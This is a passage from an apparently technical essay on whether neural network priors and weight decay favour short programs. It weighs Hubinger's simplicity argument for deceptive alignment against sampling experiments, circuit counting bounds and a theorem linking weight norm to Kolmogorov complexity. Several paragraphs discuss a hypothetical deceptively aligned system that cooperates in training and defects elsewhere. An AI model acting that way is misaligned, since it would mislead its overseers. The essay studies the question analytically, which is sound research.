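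AI systems then settled many questions in complexity theory within a few months. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of OpenAI's results up to October 7, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. On November 24 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. It shows that computing the permanent of a matrix requires circuits of more than polynomial size if the gates can only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not imply the corresponding result for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, which may be much more powerful. He adds that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

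Wide belief in a conjecture is also weaker evidence for it than it was a year ago. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how long it must take to solve a basic logic problem. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. If TC0 equaled NC1, constant-depth circuits could follow the five cups, but the counting bound and the result about the two-player game would still hold.

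### Belrose and Hubinger on fixed size

Belrose relied on these facts in a 2024 exchange with Hubinger, in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay about counting arguments. Belrose objected that deep learning searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are all fixed, not over Turing machines or circuits of varying length. Belrose concluded that Solomonoff induction and priors that penalise slow programs or large circuits do not apply, and urged Hubinger to rely on the empirical literature about how networks generalise.

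Hubinger replied that the formalism is trivial to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, that he usually does so, and that his criticism of the essay did not depend on Solomonoff induction. Belrose asked to see a version of Solomonoff's prior in which all programs have the same length. Hubinger did not derive one in the exchange. He acknowledged that little good formal analysis of deceptive alignment existed and said he now expected more from experiments.

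Suppose that a machine reads its program from left to right, and that every program marks its own end, so the machine stops reading there.

1. Let p be a program of K bits that computes the function f. Choose a length n of at least K, and draw a string of exactly n bits, with every string equally likely.
2. Any string that starts with p computes f, because the machine stops at the end of p and ignores the remaining n − K bits.
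3. There are 2^(n−K) such strings among 2^n in total.
4. The share of strings that compute f is therefore at least 2^(n−K) / 2^n = 2^−K.

Although every string has the same length and probability, shorter programs get more weight because they leave more of the string's bits free. As n grows, the share of strings that compute f approaches the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that compute f, which is the universal prior's weighting.

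If the machine also stops after T steps, programs that need longer are excluded, and a function keeps a share of at least 2^−K', where K' is the length of its shortest program that finishes in time. So Hubinger is right that neither fixed length nor fixed running time removes the preference for short programs.

But step 2 requires a machine that can stop reading, and a network has no instruction that makes it ignore the rest of its weights. This makes the remaining part of Belrose's objection, about fixed structure, harder to answer.

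### The price of silence

*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* relies on the same padding step before it extends the conclusion from programs to weights. Bushnaq credits an earlier version of the argument to Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, who applied it to noisy Turing machines. In the discussion of the talk, a participant named Kaarel replies that the step for programs does not automatically carry over to circuits. As far as he knows, it is an open problem whether a uniform draw of circuits up to some size behaves like a preference for simple ones. He suspects the claim could be false without a careful set-up, or could hold only up to a certain size.

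Circuits with freely chosen wiring come fairly close to programs. Suppose that a circuit has s gates, and that each gate picks one of the 16 possible operations on two bits and takes its two inputs from the n input bits or from earlier gates. The last gate gives the output. A function that needs only k gates can use the last k, and then the other gates can be anything at all, because nothing connects them to the output. Fixing one gate takes at most 4 + 2·log2(n + s) bits, so the function's share is at least

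2^(−k·(4 + 2·log2(n + s))).

For a function of 20 inputs that needs 50 gates, this exponent is about 1,200 bits when s is 1,000 and about 2,200 bits when s is a million. So when the wiring is part of the random draw, having a thousand times as many idle gates less than doubles the exponent. This does not settle Kaarel's question, which also depends on how much probability the complicated circuits receive.

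In an ordinary network the wiring is fixed, and every unit feeds into the next layer. A unit has no effect on the output only if its weights happen to cancel its contribution. For example, a network might have 20 inputs, one layer of 1,000 units and a single output, with every weight an 8-bit number drawn uniformly. Each unit then has 20 incoming weights, an adjustable offset and one outgoing weight, for a total of 22 numbers, or 176 bits. A function might need ten of these units.

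| Part of the count | Bits |
|---|---|
| Setting the ten working units exactly | 1,760 |
| Setting the other 990 outgoing weights to zero | 7,920 |
| Saving, because any ten units in any order will do | about −100 |
| Total | about 9,580 |

The function's share is at least 2^−9,580. The other 21 numbers of each silenced unit are ignored because they can take any value once the outgoing weight is zero. Most of the 9,580 bits go to silencing units the function does not use. Silencing a million units would take about eight million bits, whereas a 1,760-bit program would keep the same share no matter how much padding followed it.

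Silencing the idle units can take fewer bits than this. If only the sign of the output matters, their outgoing weights can be small instead of exactly zero. If any value in the middle sixteenth of the range is small enough, each idle unit takes 4 bits instead of 8. Other settings can also produce the same function, for example with two units that cancel each other out. The total in the table is therefore an upper limit on the number of bits needed.

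The bits needed to silence idle units also matter less when comparing two functions. A function that needs eleven units has one more unit to set and one fewer to silence, so the same count gives about 9,740 bits. The smaller function needs roughly 158 fewer bits, nearly the full 176 bits of a unit, because the bits for silencing idle units almost cancel. This comparison is only suggestive, because it compares two lower bounds.

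The bits needed to silence the unused units do affect how much data the learner needs. By the dominance bound, a predictor that averages over all weight settings may lose up to 9,580 bits more than the ten-unit function. If the unused units did not have to be silenced, the limit would be about 1,660 bits.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions computable by much narrower networks take up disproportionately large regions of a wide feedforward network's parameter space, but they caution that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program. A small circuit can be written as a short program by listing its gates, but a short program that loops a billion times may have no small circuit. The result therefore supports a preference for functions with small circuits more than a preference for all functions with short programs.

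### Running the network again and again

Language models get around the fixed depth of a pass by running many passes. The model produces a token, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the model reads the longer text on its next pass. This loop runs outside the circuit and can continue for as long as the software allows. In the five-cup example, the model can write down the order after each rearrangement, so each pass needs to apply only one rearrangement to the latest order, however long the list is.

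Theorists have shown that such a system can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces these proofs back to Pérez and colleagues (2021), whose transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Earlier constructions needed numerical precision or a context window that grew with the length of the computation.

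Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, remove the need for growing precision. Their construction simulates a Post machine, which keeps all its data in a queue. At each step the machine takes a symbol from the front and adds symbols at the back, and by cycling through the data it can compute everything a Turing machine can. In the transformer, the context window serves as the queue, with the oldest tokens at the front and new ones at the back. A single transformer with a fixed number of bits can then compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right Turing machine and the window is long enough. Li and Wang also show that a window of length s(n), up to a constant factor, lets the transformer solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with that much memory.

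Looping the layers is another way to get more steps. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains designs that send the data through the same block of layers several times before producing a token, and discusses unconfirmed rumours that GPT-6 Astra uses such a design. With a fixed number of loops, the network is still a circuit of fixed depth, though it reuses its weights. Turing completeness would require both the number of loops and the memory to grow without limit.

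No deployed system has unlimited memory. A window of a million tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072, holds 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. If the model always picks the most probable token and has no other storage, its window must eventually match an earlier one, and from then on its output repeats. Laptops are also finite, and Turing machines are still a useful model of them, but the limit matters when a proof adjusts the model to the length of the input. 机器之心's *ICML 2026 观点论文* (2026) reports on a position paper from Renmin University of China about whether such proofs concern one deployed model or a family of models that changes with the input. According to the article, what a fixed model can do depends on how the system manages its context.

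### Programs in the prompt and programs in the weights

Turing completeness concerns what a system can do at run time with suitable weights and a suitable prompt, while the network prior concerns how often random weights produce each behaviour. In Li and Wang's construction, the weights form one chosen interpreter and the prompt contains the program. If someone fed that transformer random prompts, the padding derivation would apply to them almost unchanged, and outputs with short programs would come up most often.

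Training, however, adjusts the weights, and the theorem does not establish what share of weight settings act as interpreters. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) also constructs one fixed transformer that computes different functions when only the prompt changes, but it acknowledges that the existence of such a transformer does not mean that training will find it.

The counting bound also holds when the network runs in a loop. If the surrounding software and the rule for choosing tokens are fixed, the weights determine the behaviour of the whole system, so 2^(bP) settings of the weights still give at most 2^(bP) behaviours. Step-by-step generation changes which behaviours are possible and how many weights each one needs. For example, a network needs about ten copies of the combining rule in successive layers to follow 1,024 rearrangements in a single pass. If it writes down each intermediate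 order instead, it needs the rule only once, as a program does.

The same goes for the extra reasoning that Hubinger's deceptive system must do before it cooperates. In a single pass, each stage of that reasoning needs its own layers and weights. If the system reasons in text, it can reuse the same weights for every stage, so the number of weights it needs comes closer to the length of a program. The developers may then be able to read the reasoning.

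## Which functions random weights favour

We can estimate a small network's prior directly by repeatedly drawing all its weights at random and recording the function it computes. This gives an estimate of each function's share of the weight settings, at least for functions common enough to appear in the sample, whereas counting the bits needed to switch off unused units gave only a lower limit on that share.

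### Sampling a small network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that take seven bits and return 0 or 1. Seven bits have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 answers specifies each function completely. With two input bits, for example, the string 0110 stands for the function that returns 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. For seven bits there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

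The main network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute all of these functions. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and the network's final output counted as 1 whenever it was above zero. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero with an adjustable width, σ_w, and sampled up to 10^8 complete sets of weights at each width.

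Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they used a stand-in based on the Lempel-Ziv compression method, which cuts a string into patterns, starting a new one whenever it meets a stretch that has not occurred before. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the formula. For a table of 128 bits, the complexity is 7 (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the average number of patterns found reading the string forwards and backwards. The alternating table 0101… has three patterns (a 0, a 1, and a copy of the preceding text that runs to the end), so its complexity is 21. The two constant tables have a complexity of 7 by definition.

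At σ_w = 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies also closely followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1 / (88.7 · r). By this formula, the most common function turns up in about one draw in 89, whereas its probability would be 3 × 10^−39 if all functions were equally likely.

A hundred million draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^−8, or about 2^−27. The rest of the curve, down to 38 orders of magnitude, is an estimate. Mingard and colleagues calculated it by dividing the measured probability of each level of complexity by the number of functions at that level, which they had also partly extrapolated. They could check the lower end of the curve on functions of four bits, because there are only 65,536 of them. The rarest of these functions they observed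 were much less common than under a uniform draw, as the estimate for the larger system implies.

### Frequency against numbers

Random weights produce each simple function often, but there are few simple functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of things one can describe. If each has a probability of about 2^−K, their total probability is about 2^K · 2^−K, which is the same for every K.

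Zipf's law gives the same result. The functions between places 2^k and 2^(k+1) on the list have a combined probability of ln 2 / 88.7, or 1/128, whatever k is. If the list runs from simple to complex, each extra bit of complexity therefore adds the same amount of probability. Mingard and colleagues found that the distribution over complexity levels was nearly flat at σ_w = 1. A random network is about as likely to compute some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 30, although any particular function of complexity 30 is about 2^70 times as likely as a particular function of complexity 100.

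This affects the sixth premise of the simplicity argument, that the shortest algorithm of each kind can represent all the others. Suppose the shortest deceptive algorithm takes 100 bits and the shortest aligned one takes 110, and that each kind has 2^j variants that are j bits longer. At each extra length, the deceptive variants have a combined weight of 2^j · 2^−(100+j) = 2^−100, and the aligned ones 2^−110, so the shortest algorithm has only a small part of its kind's total weight. Comparing the two shortest algorithms still gives the right odds of 1,024 to 1, but only because both kinds gain variants at the same rate.

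### Raising the weight scale

The balance depends on the width of the bell curve the weights are drawn from. When the weights of a tanh network are large, its units behave like switches. Two inputs that differ in a single bit set some of the switches differently, the next layer magnifies the difference, and after enough layers the two outputs are nearly unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

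One can calculate the prior exactly in the extreme case. For infinitely wide layers, the outputs on the 128 inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlations go to zero as depth and σ_w grow without limit. Each answer is then an independent fair coin toss, so every table has probability 2^−128 and the network has no inductive bias. With small weights and large offsets, all the outputs instead become perfectly correlated, so the network gives every input the same answer.

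At σ_w = 8 the ten-layer network lies between these extremes. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are still about 10^25 (2^83) times as likely as the average function, compared with about 2^121 times for the most common function on the Zipf curve. So a strong preference for simple functions can still be too weak to offset their small number. If a function's probability falls as 2^(−αK) with α below 1, the total probability at each level of complexity grows as 2^((1−α)K). With α = 0.8, a level 100 bits higher has about a million times more probability, and nearly every draw gives a complex function. The shortest algorithm of a kind would then be a poor guide to the kind's total probability, since the longer variants would together be more likely.

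To measure the effect on learning, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 table entries until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test entries. Across 1,000 runs for each target, the σ_w = 1 networks did far better than chance on simple targets and significantly better than the σ_w = 8 networks. Both did badly on very complex targets. The σ_w = 1 networks typically learned a function simpler than the target, and the σ_w = 8 networks a more complex one. Mingard and colleagues also examined 10,000 networks trained on 100 entries, and found no solutions of complexity above about 70 at σ_w = 1 and none below about 70 at σ_w = 8.

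Changing σ_w also changes where training starts, so these test errors alone do not separate the effect of the prior from that of the starting point. However, a calculation based on the measured prior and the training data, without modelling the training method, predicted the complexities of the trained networks well.

Drawing weights from wider bell curves and adding more layers also raised the test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On MNIST, wider bell curves also made random networks compute more complex functions. There are too many possible images to list a function's output for each, so complexity here meant the share of images that have a differently classified point close by.

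σ_w hardly affects the prior of networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network has no offsets, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number. The output keeps its sign, so the network computes the same yes-or-no function. The ReLU prior looks much like the tanh prior at σ_w = 1. Mingard and colleagues call the σ_w = 8 network artefactual, and engineers don't normally start training at that value.

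Two tanh networks with the same architecture can compute exactly the same functions but have very different priors, because the prior also depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn. A reference machine and a fair coin together determine the universal prior, but Solomonoff's theory is less sensitive to the choice of random source. Sterkenburg explains that many other random sources can generate the programs and, with a compatible machine, still give a universal prior that dominates every computable predictor. In a deep tanh network, changing the weight distribution can remove the preference for simple functions altogether.

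### An upper limit on frequency

Mingard and colleagues connect their measurements to a bound that Kamal Dingle and colleagues published in 2018 for a much wider range of systems that turn inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b).

Here K̃ is any suitable computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and on the stand-in, but are the same for every function f. The idea behind it comes from a theorem of Levin's about universal machines, and a version for true Kolmogorov complexity takes four steps if the weights have finite precision:

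1. A program can go through every setting of the weights, work out which function each one computes, and add up the probabilities. This gives P(f) for every f.
2. From these probabilities the program can build a code in which each function f has a codeword of at most log2(1/P(f)) + 1 bits.
3. The program followed by the codeword for f prints f. The program contains only the architecture, the weight distribution and some instructions, which take c bits whatever f is.
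4. Hence K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + 1 + c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c + 1).

So a function that random weights often produce must have a short description. But c could easily be several hundred bits, and no table of 128 bits needs a program much longer than 128 bits. For tables this small, the right-hand side can be greater than 1, in which case the bound excludes nothing. *Neural Networks are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges that the rigorous result covers only sufficiently complex functions, and that theorists do not fully understand why the version with computable stand-ins works so well on small systems. The paper also notes that the bound does not explain why networks are biased. Even the uniform prior of the extreme chaotic network satisfies the version derived above.

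The constant a determines how much each unit of measured complexity lowers the limit on a function's probability. Dingle's rough estimate for it is the logarithm of the number of possible functions divided by the highest measured complexity. Among 10^8 random tables, the highest Lempel-Ziv complexity was 179, which gives a ≈ 128/179, or about 0.7. A difference of ten units would then change the limit by a factor of about 2^7 = 128, whereas ten bits of program length change a universal prior's weight by a factor of 1,024. The flat distribution over levels does not depend on these units, because stretching the scale equally slows the growth in the number of functions and the fall in their probability. But anyone who uses these measurements to estimate how much more likely simpler goals are needs to know a.

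### Simple functions that random weights rarely produce

There is no matching lower bound. For functions of five bits, the 2023 version by Mingard and colleagues compares two tables of 32 entries. One repeats 0011 eight times, which copies the second-to-last input bit, and the other repeats 1001 eight times, which outputs 1 when the last two input bits agree. Both tables contain sixteen 1s and break into four Lempel-Ziv patterns, so they have the same complexity of 20. Networks with σ_w = 1 learn the first function well, but the second never appeared in 10^8 random draws, although it would be expected about 95 times if its probability were 2^−20.

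Simple but rare functions come from unusually regular weight settings. Most settings, like most long strings of coin tosses, have no pattern, so few can produce these functions. For the same reason, these functions together make up only a small part of the total probability. A randomly drawn network therefore usually computes a function about as simple as its frequency suggests, but we cannot infer from a function's simplicity that it is common. The simplicity argument depends on that second inference, because it goes from a goal being short to training being likely to produce it.

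Rare functions are not always hard to learn. With seven input bits and 100 training examples, networks generalised well on the function whose truth table repeats 1001, and even on parity, which indicates whether the number of 1s in the input is even.

Some other functions have short programs but tables that look random. For example, a function of 20 bits has a table with 1,048,576 entries, which could be the binary digits of π. If a program for those digits takes 1,000 bits, a universal prior gives the function a weight of at least 2^−1,000. A Lempel-Ziv compressor, however, can barely shorten the digits. If the measured rule holds at this size, random weights produce the function with a probability of roughly 2^−1,000,000, about the same as for a table of coin tosses. Sampling could not check a probability that small, but no experiment so far suggests that networks favour such functions.

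### Lopsided tables and narrow networks

For the simplest network of all, one can prove that a bias exists. A perceptron without an offset multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the sum is above zero. Let t be the number of the 2^n possible inputs to which it answers 1. The 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues proves that every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^−n, provided that each weight is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the signs of the others and the sizes of all the weights. One can see why as follows:

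1. Choose the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. All 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely.
2. Let A be the total size of the negative weights. Flip every input bit that has a negative weight. The perceptron then answers 1 exactly when the sizes at the flipped input's 1s add up to more than A.
3. Each subset of the weights has its own total size, so t is the number of subsets whose total exceeds A.
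4. Each pattern of signs makes a different subset negative. As the pattern varies, A takes each place in the ranking of subset totals once, and t takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 once.

With weights of size 1 and 2, for example, the four subset totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The value of t is 3 if neither weight is negative, 2 if only the first is, 1 if only the second is, and 0 if both are.

With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions a perceptron can compute with exactly one 1 in their outputs share another 1/128, or 1/896 each on average. Many more functions share the 1/128 when about half the outputs are 1. An individual function with mostly 0s or mostly 1s is therefore much more likely than an individual balanced one, which Mingard and colleagues describe as a bias towards low entropy. They also prove that for infinitely wide ReLU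 networks the bias gets stronger with each added layer.

Lopsided tables are simple because one can describe them by listing their few exceptions. Part of the measured preference for simplicity is therefore a preference for giving nearly always the same answer. But among tables with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, simple ones such as 0101… still turn up much more often than average, so there is also a preference for simplicity that lopsidedness doesn't explain. This second preference is weaker when the weights come from a flat distribution than when they come from a bell curve, although the result about t is the same for both.

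Dingle's bound limits how common a complex function can be. Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) instead prove a lower bound, showing that functions much narrower networks can compute take up a disproportionately large share of the weight settings. That share can still be tiny. For example, the table of repeated 1001s never appeared in 10^8 draws from a network 40 units wide, although a ten-layer network with two units in its first layer and one in each later layer can compute it.

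### Transformers and longer inputs

Seven-bit inputs are very short, and language models are transformers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that read a string of N bits and give a yes-or-no answer. It measures a function's sensitivity, which for a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone.

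| Function | Answers 1 when | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | the number of 1s is even | N | none |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | none |
| MAJORITY | more than half the bits are 1 | about √N | nearly all |

Kövér and colleagues prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, the network computes a function with at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of sensitivity zero, once the input length N is large enough. Here L is the number of layers and D is the length of the vectors inside the network. With 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the exponent is about 27. The settings that compute a function with fewer such inputs have a total volume of zero. PARITY and FIRST have no inputs of sensitivity zero, so random weights almost surely compute neither. MAJORITY has about 2^N, far above the threshold, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture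 that the settings that compute it have a positive volume.

This happens because the attention step averages over all positions. When the weights are limited in size, changing one of N bits shifts that average by only about 1/N. A later step that rescales each vector to a standard spread can amplify this small difference, but only if the spread was very close to zero before rescaling, and few weight settings produce that.

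FIRST is the clearest case so far of a function that random weights rarely produce even though it has a very short program, which reads one bit and prints it. Like the table of repeated 0011s, which small fully connected networks learn easily, FIRST copies one input bit. So changing the architecture can make an easy function almost absent, much as changing the reference machine can reverse which of two strings is shorter to describe. The theorem applies only to a single setting of the weights that must give clear answers at every input length, with a fixed scheme for marking positions, so FIRST may still have some share of the weight settings at any one length.

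In experiments, randomly initialised transformers had sensitivities heavily concentrated near zero, and this tendency persisted after training. It can also lead a trained network to learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers transformers trained on inputs in which noise has corrupted some of the bits, and argues that the best rule for predicting from such inputs is usually less sensitive than the true function. Across 3,200 randomly generated functions that depend on only a few bits, transformers tended to do worse at learning the true function when its sensitivity differed more from that of the best rule.

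### Whether the measured bias is Solomonoff's

Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction, since both keep every hypothesis in principle but favour simpler ones exponentially. In the 2023 version of their paper, they leave open whether the connections are superficial or profound.

Sterkenburg doubts that the measured prior is a useful, or even meaningful, proxy for Solomonoff's, because no computable predictor keeps Solomonoff's guarantee and a bias that matches one compressor is only one among many. He instead sees the finding as a starting point for studying which kinds of data suit this bias.

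His objection is stronger because the tables are so short. An interpreter between two compact programming languages can take hundreds of bits, which is more than the whole range of complexities that 128-bit tables can have. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to Solomonoff, note that universal priors can spread their probability over sequences of any fixed length in any way. Some universal prior therefore agrees with the σ_w = 1 network on these tables, another agrees with the σ_w = 8 network, and no result of the sampling experiment could have conflicted with every universal prior.

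Lempel-Ziv complexity does not exactly match which functions random weights favour either. Seven of the functions on seven bits copy one of the input bits. The weights on all the inputs come from the same bell curve, so swapping two inputs changes no probabilities, and random weights produce all seven functions equally often. Yet the tables for the first and last bits have a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 21 and the other five have 28, because the method depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. If probabilities were exactly proportional to 2^−K, with K as the Lempel-Ziv complexity, copying the first or last bit would each be 128 times as common as copying any other bit.

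The pattern also appears with measures other than Lempel-Ziv. Mingard and colleagues found the same qualitative difference between ordinary and chaotic networks when they used the entropy of the table or the length of a logical formula for it. These results do not show a preference for short programs, because the digits of π look complex by all three measures even though a short program generates them. Formula length is the closest of the three to circuit size, the measure that the result about narrow networks also supports.

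Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend a more modest position. Louis also co-authored the sampling experiments. They wrote a year before Sterkenburg's chapter, in reply to another philosopher, Daniel Herrmann, who had objected that what counts as simple depends on the choice of encoding. They accept this and regard it as unavoidable, because whether a learner can learn something also seems to depend on how it represents the possibilities. They defend ordering hypotheses by description length as a practical way to search when one knows little about the target, without claiming that simplicity is a sign of truth. In their view, another measure with a natural lowest value could in principle be used instead. They describe the bias of neural networks as a soft, exponential preference for simpler functions that offsets the growing number of complex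 ones.

This version largely survives Sterkenburg's criticism because it does not rely on Solomonoff's guarantee. But it also provides weaker support for the simplicity argument, since a measured bias has a specific strength for a given architecture and weight scale, and the experiments establish it for small tables of answers, not for goals.

Hubinger ranks algorithms, but the network prior ranks functions, so two algorithms that give the same output on every input count as one function with one probability, even if their goals differ. If an aligned system and a deceptive one behave alike throughout training, their prior probabilities can differ only because of what they would do on other inputs. In these experiments, the regularity of a function's whole table of answers predicts how often the function appears. A goal with a very short description can produce a highly irregular table, for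 instance if it leads a system to cooperate on some inputs and defect on others in a complicated pattern.

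## Whether small weights mean short programs

The sampling experiments used networks with random weights. Engineers usually also push the weights towards zero during training, and a 2026 theorem links small weights directly to Kolmogorov complexity.

The standard way to keep weights small is weight decay. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight w by the rule

new w = w − η · (slope of the error at w) − η · λ · w.

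Here η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. The last term moves every weight a small fraction of the way to zero, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. These steps are gradient descent on a penalised objective of the kind described earlier, with λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights as the penalty. If a small sum of squares meant a short program, weight decay would penalise program length.

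### A theorem about looped networks

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs for looped transformers. Such a network adds an empty position to its context after each round of the loop and stops when a designated output becomes positive. With no limit on rounds or memory, it is Turing complete. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a multiple of a fixed number δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

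Many networks of this kind, of different widths, compute the same function f. Let S(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights among them. Then

S(f) / δ² ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same is true for the sum of absolute weights, with δ in place of δ².

Suppose for simplicity that δ = 1. Every non-zero weight then adds at least 1 to the sum of squares, and weights of 1 and −1 add exactly 1. S(f) is therefore close to the smallest number of non-zero weights a network can use to compute f. Musat gets a lower bound on this number by turning networks into programs, and an upper bound by turning programs into networks.

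### From weights to a program, and back

Take a network that computes f with N non-zero weights. A short program can describe it as follows:

1. Remove every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, since its value is always zero. At most N units remain, however wide the network was.
2. For each row of each weight matrix, record how many non-zero weights it contains. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
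3. Record the column of each non-zero weight, which takes log2 N bits per weight.
4. Record the values. With constant precision, this takes a fixed number of bits per weight at most.
5. Add a simulator for looped transformers, whose length does not depend on f.

The total is N·log2 N bits plus terms proportional to N. K(f) is at most this total, so N must be at least roughly K(f) / log2 K(f).

For the other direction, a program can be stored in the pattern of zeros. A 4×4 matrix with exactly two 1s can be filled in 120 ways, which is enough to encode any six-bit string, so each 1 carries three bits through its position. In a larger and emptier matrix, each 1 has more possible positions and so carries more bits. With a suitable matrix for an n-bit program, the number of bits per 1 approaches log2 n, so about n / log2 n non-zero weights can hold the program.

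The network must also be able to read its own weights. Musat gives it a counter for the current row and another for the current column. In each round, the network multiplies the matrix by the column counter, which picks out one column. It then adds 1 in the current row, subtracts 1 everywhere and replaces negative numbers with zero. In the current row, an entry of 1 gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and an entry of 0 gives 0. Every other row gives 0, so the sum over all rows is the entry at the current position.

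One part of the network writes these entries into the context one by one. For a matrix with b rows and b columns, this part needs at most 11b + 10 further weights, which is negligible for very long programs. A second part, which is the same for every program, decodes the program and runs it on the input.

### A program of a million bits

If K(f) is a million bits, log2 K(f) is about 19.9 and the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights. The actual construction needs many more at this size. Musat's matrix has 2,518 rows and about 375,000 1s, and the reader adds up to 28,000 weights. A matrix with 4,200 rows would require fewer weights in total, with about 115,000 1s and 46,000 weights for the reader. Even for a program of a trillion bits, the number of 1s in Musat's matrix is more than twice the formula's figure.

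This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the limit, but it means the theorem can't be used to rank two functions of similar complexity. An error of 1% in 50,000 weights is 500 weights, or roughly 10,000 bits of program, far more than the 30-bit difference between the two goals in the earlier example.

### Tuning the penalty to the task

The best single hypothesis f under the universal prior minimises K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, plus the number of bits needed to encode the data given f. Weight decay instead penalises something close to K(f) / log2 K(f). The weight decay coefficient λ therefore has to grow with the difficulty of the task to compensate for the division by log2 K(f).

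Musat proves that if λ is close to log2 B, where B is the smallest possible total of data bits and program bits, the function that minimises the penalised error has a total length whose ratio to B approaches 1. This assumes δ = 1, a penalty of λ times the sum of squares, and an error measured in bits over the whole training set. If B is a million bits, λ should be about 20, and if B is a billion bits, about 30. Nobody knows B in advance, but a rough estimate is enough because doubling B raises log2 B by only 1.

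The function that weight decay selects need not be the most probable one under the universal prior. If the shortest total description length is a million bits, a function with a total of 1,001,000 bits is within 0.1% of it, but the extra 1,000 bits make that function 2^1000 times less probable under the universal prior. So weight decay could compress the data almost as well as possible and still select a function to which the universal prior gives almost no probability.

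Musat states that the result covers only global optima, the best weight settings across networks of every size, and does not describe training. The result also requires looped networks that can run any program, so it does not apply to an ordinary transformer's forward pass.

Within its scope, the theorem helps explain why very large networks can generalise. If a looped network fits all n training examples and always halts, with high probability its error rate on new examples is below roughly (S·log2 S + C·S) / n, where S is its sum of squared weights and C is a constant. The total number of weights does not appear in this bound. With S = 50,000 and a hundred million examples, the first term is about 0.8%.

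### Why the result does not extend to random weights

A preference for the single best function is weaker than a full prior, which has to give every function a probability. Musat also asks whether random weights in looped networks reproduce the universal prior, and gets a partly negative answer. He draws every weight independently from the same distribution, which may change with the size of the network, and lets the networks grow without limit. The result depends on the expected number of non-zero weights.

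As the number of weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network whose squared weights sum to less than any fixed bound goes to zero. This holds for any fixed distribution of weights that sometimes gives a non-zero weight.

If the expected number of non-zero weights instead approaches a finite value μ, almost none of the networks ever output anything. To produce a symbol or stop, a network must have an internal number with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the relevant output. In a network with d weights, the probability that such a number exists is at most about 2μ²/d. If a thousand non-zero weights are expected, this bound is 0.2% for a network with a billion weights and 0.0002% for one with a trillion.

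In the first case, a network with a large sum of squares can still compute a simple function, and Musat does not know whether such networks might yield a reasonable prior over programs. The result doesn't contradict the sampling experiments, which used ordinary networks of fixed size.

One could try to build a prior directly from the theorem, by giving each function a weight of β^(−S(f)) for some number β above 1. These weights add up to infinity whatever β is. With δ = 1, roughly N^N different functions need about N non-zero weights, because each of the N weights can go in about N places. Their combined weight is about

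N^N · β^(−N) = (N/β)^N,

which grows without limit once N is larger than β. Raising β only delays this. The universal prior avoids the problem because each extra bit of program length at most doubles the number of programs and always halves their weight. Here each extra non-zero weight multiplies the number of functions by an ever larger factor, while the penalty for it stays the same. This is also why λ has to grow with the task.

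### Residual networks and small circuits

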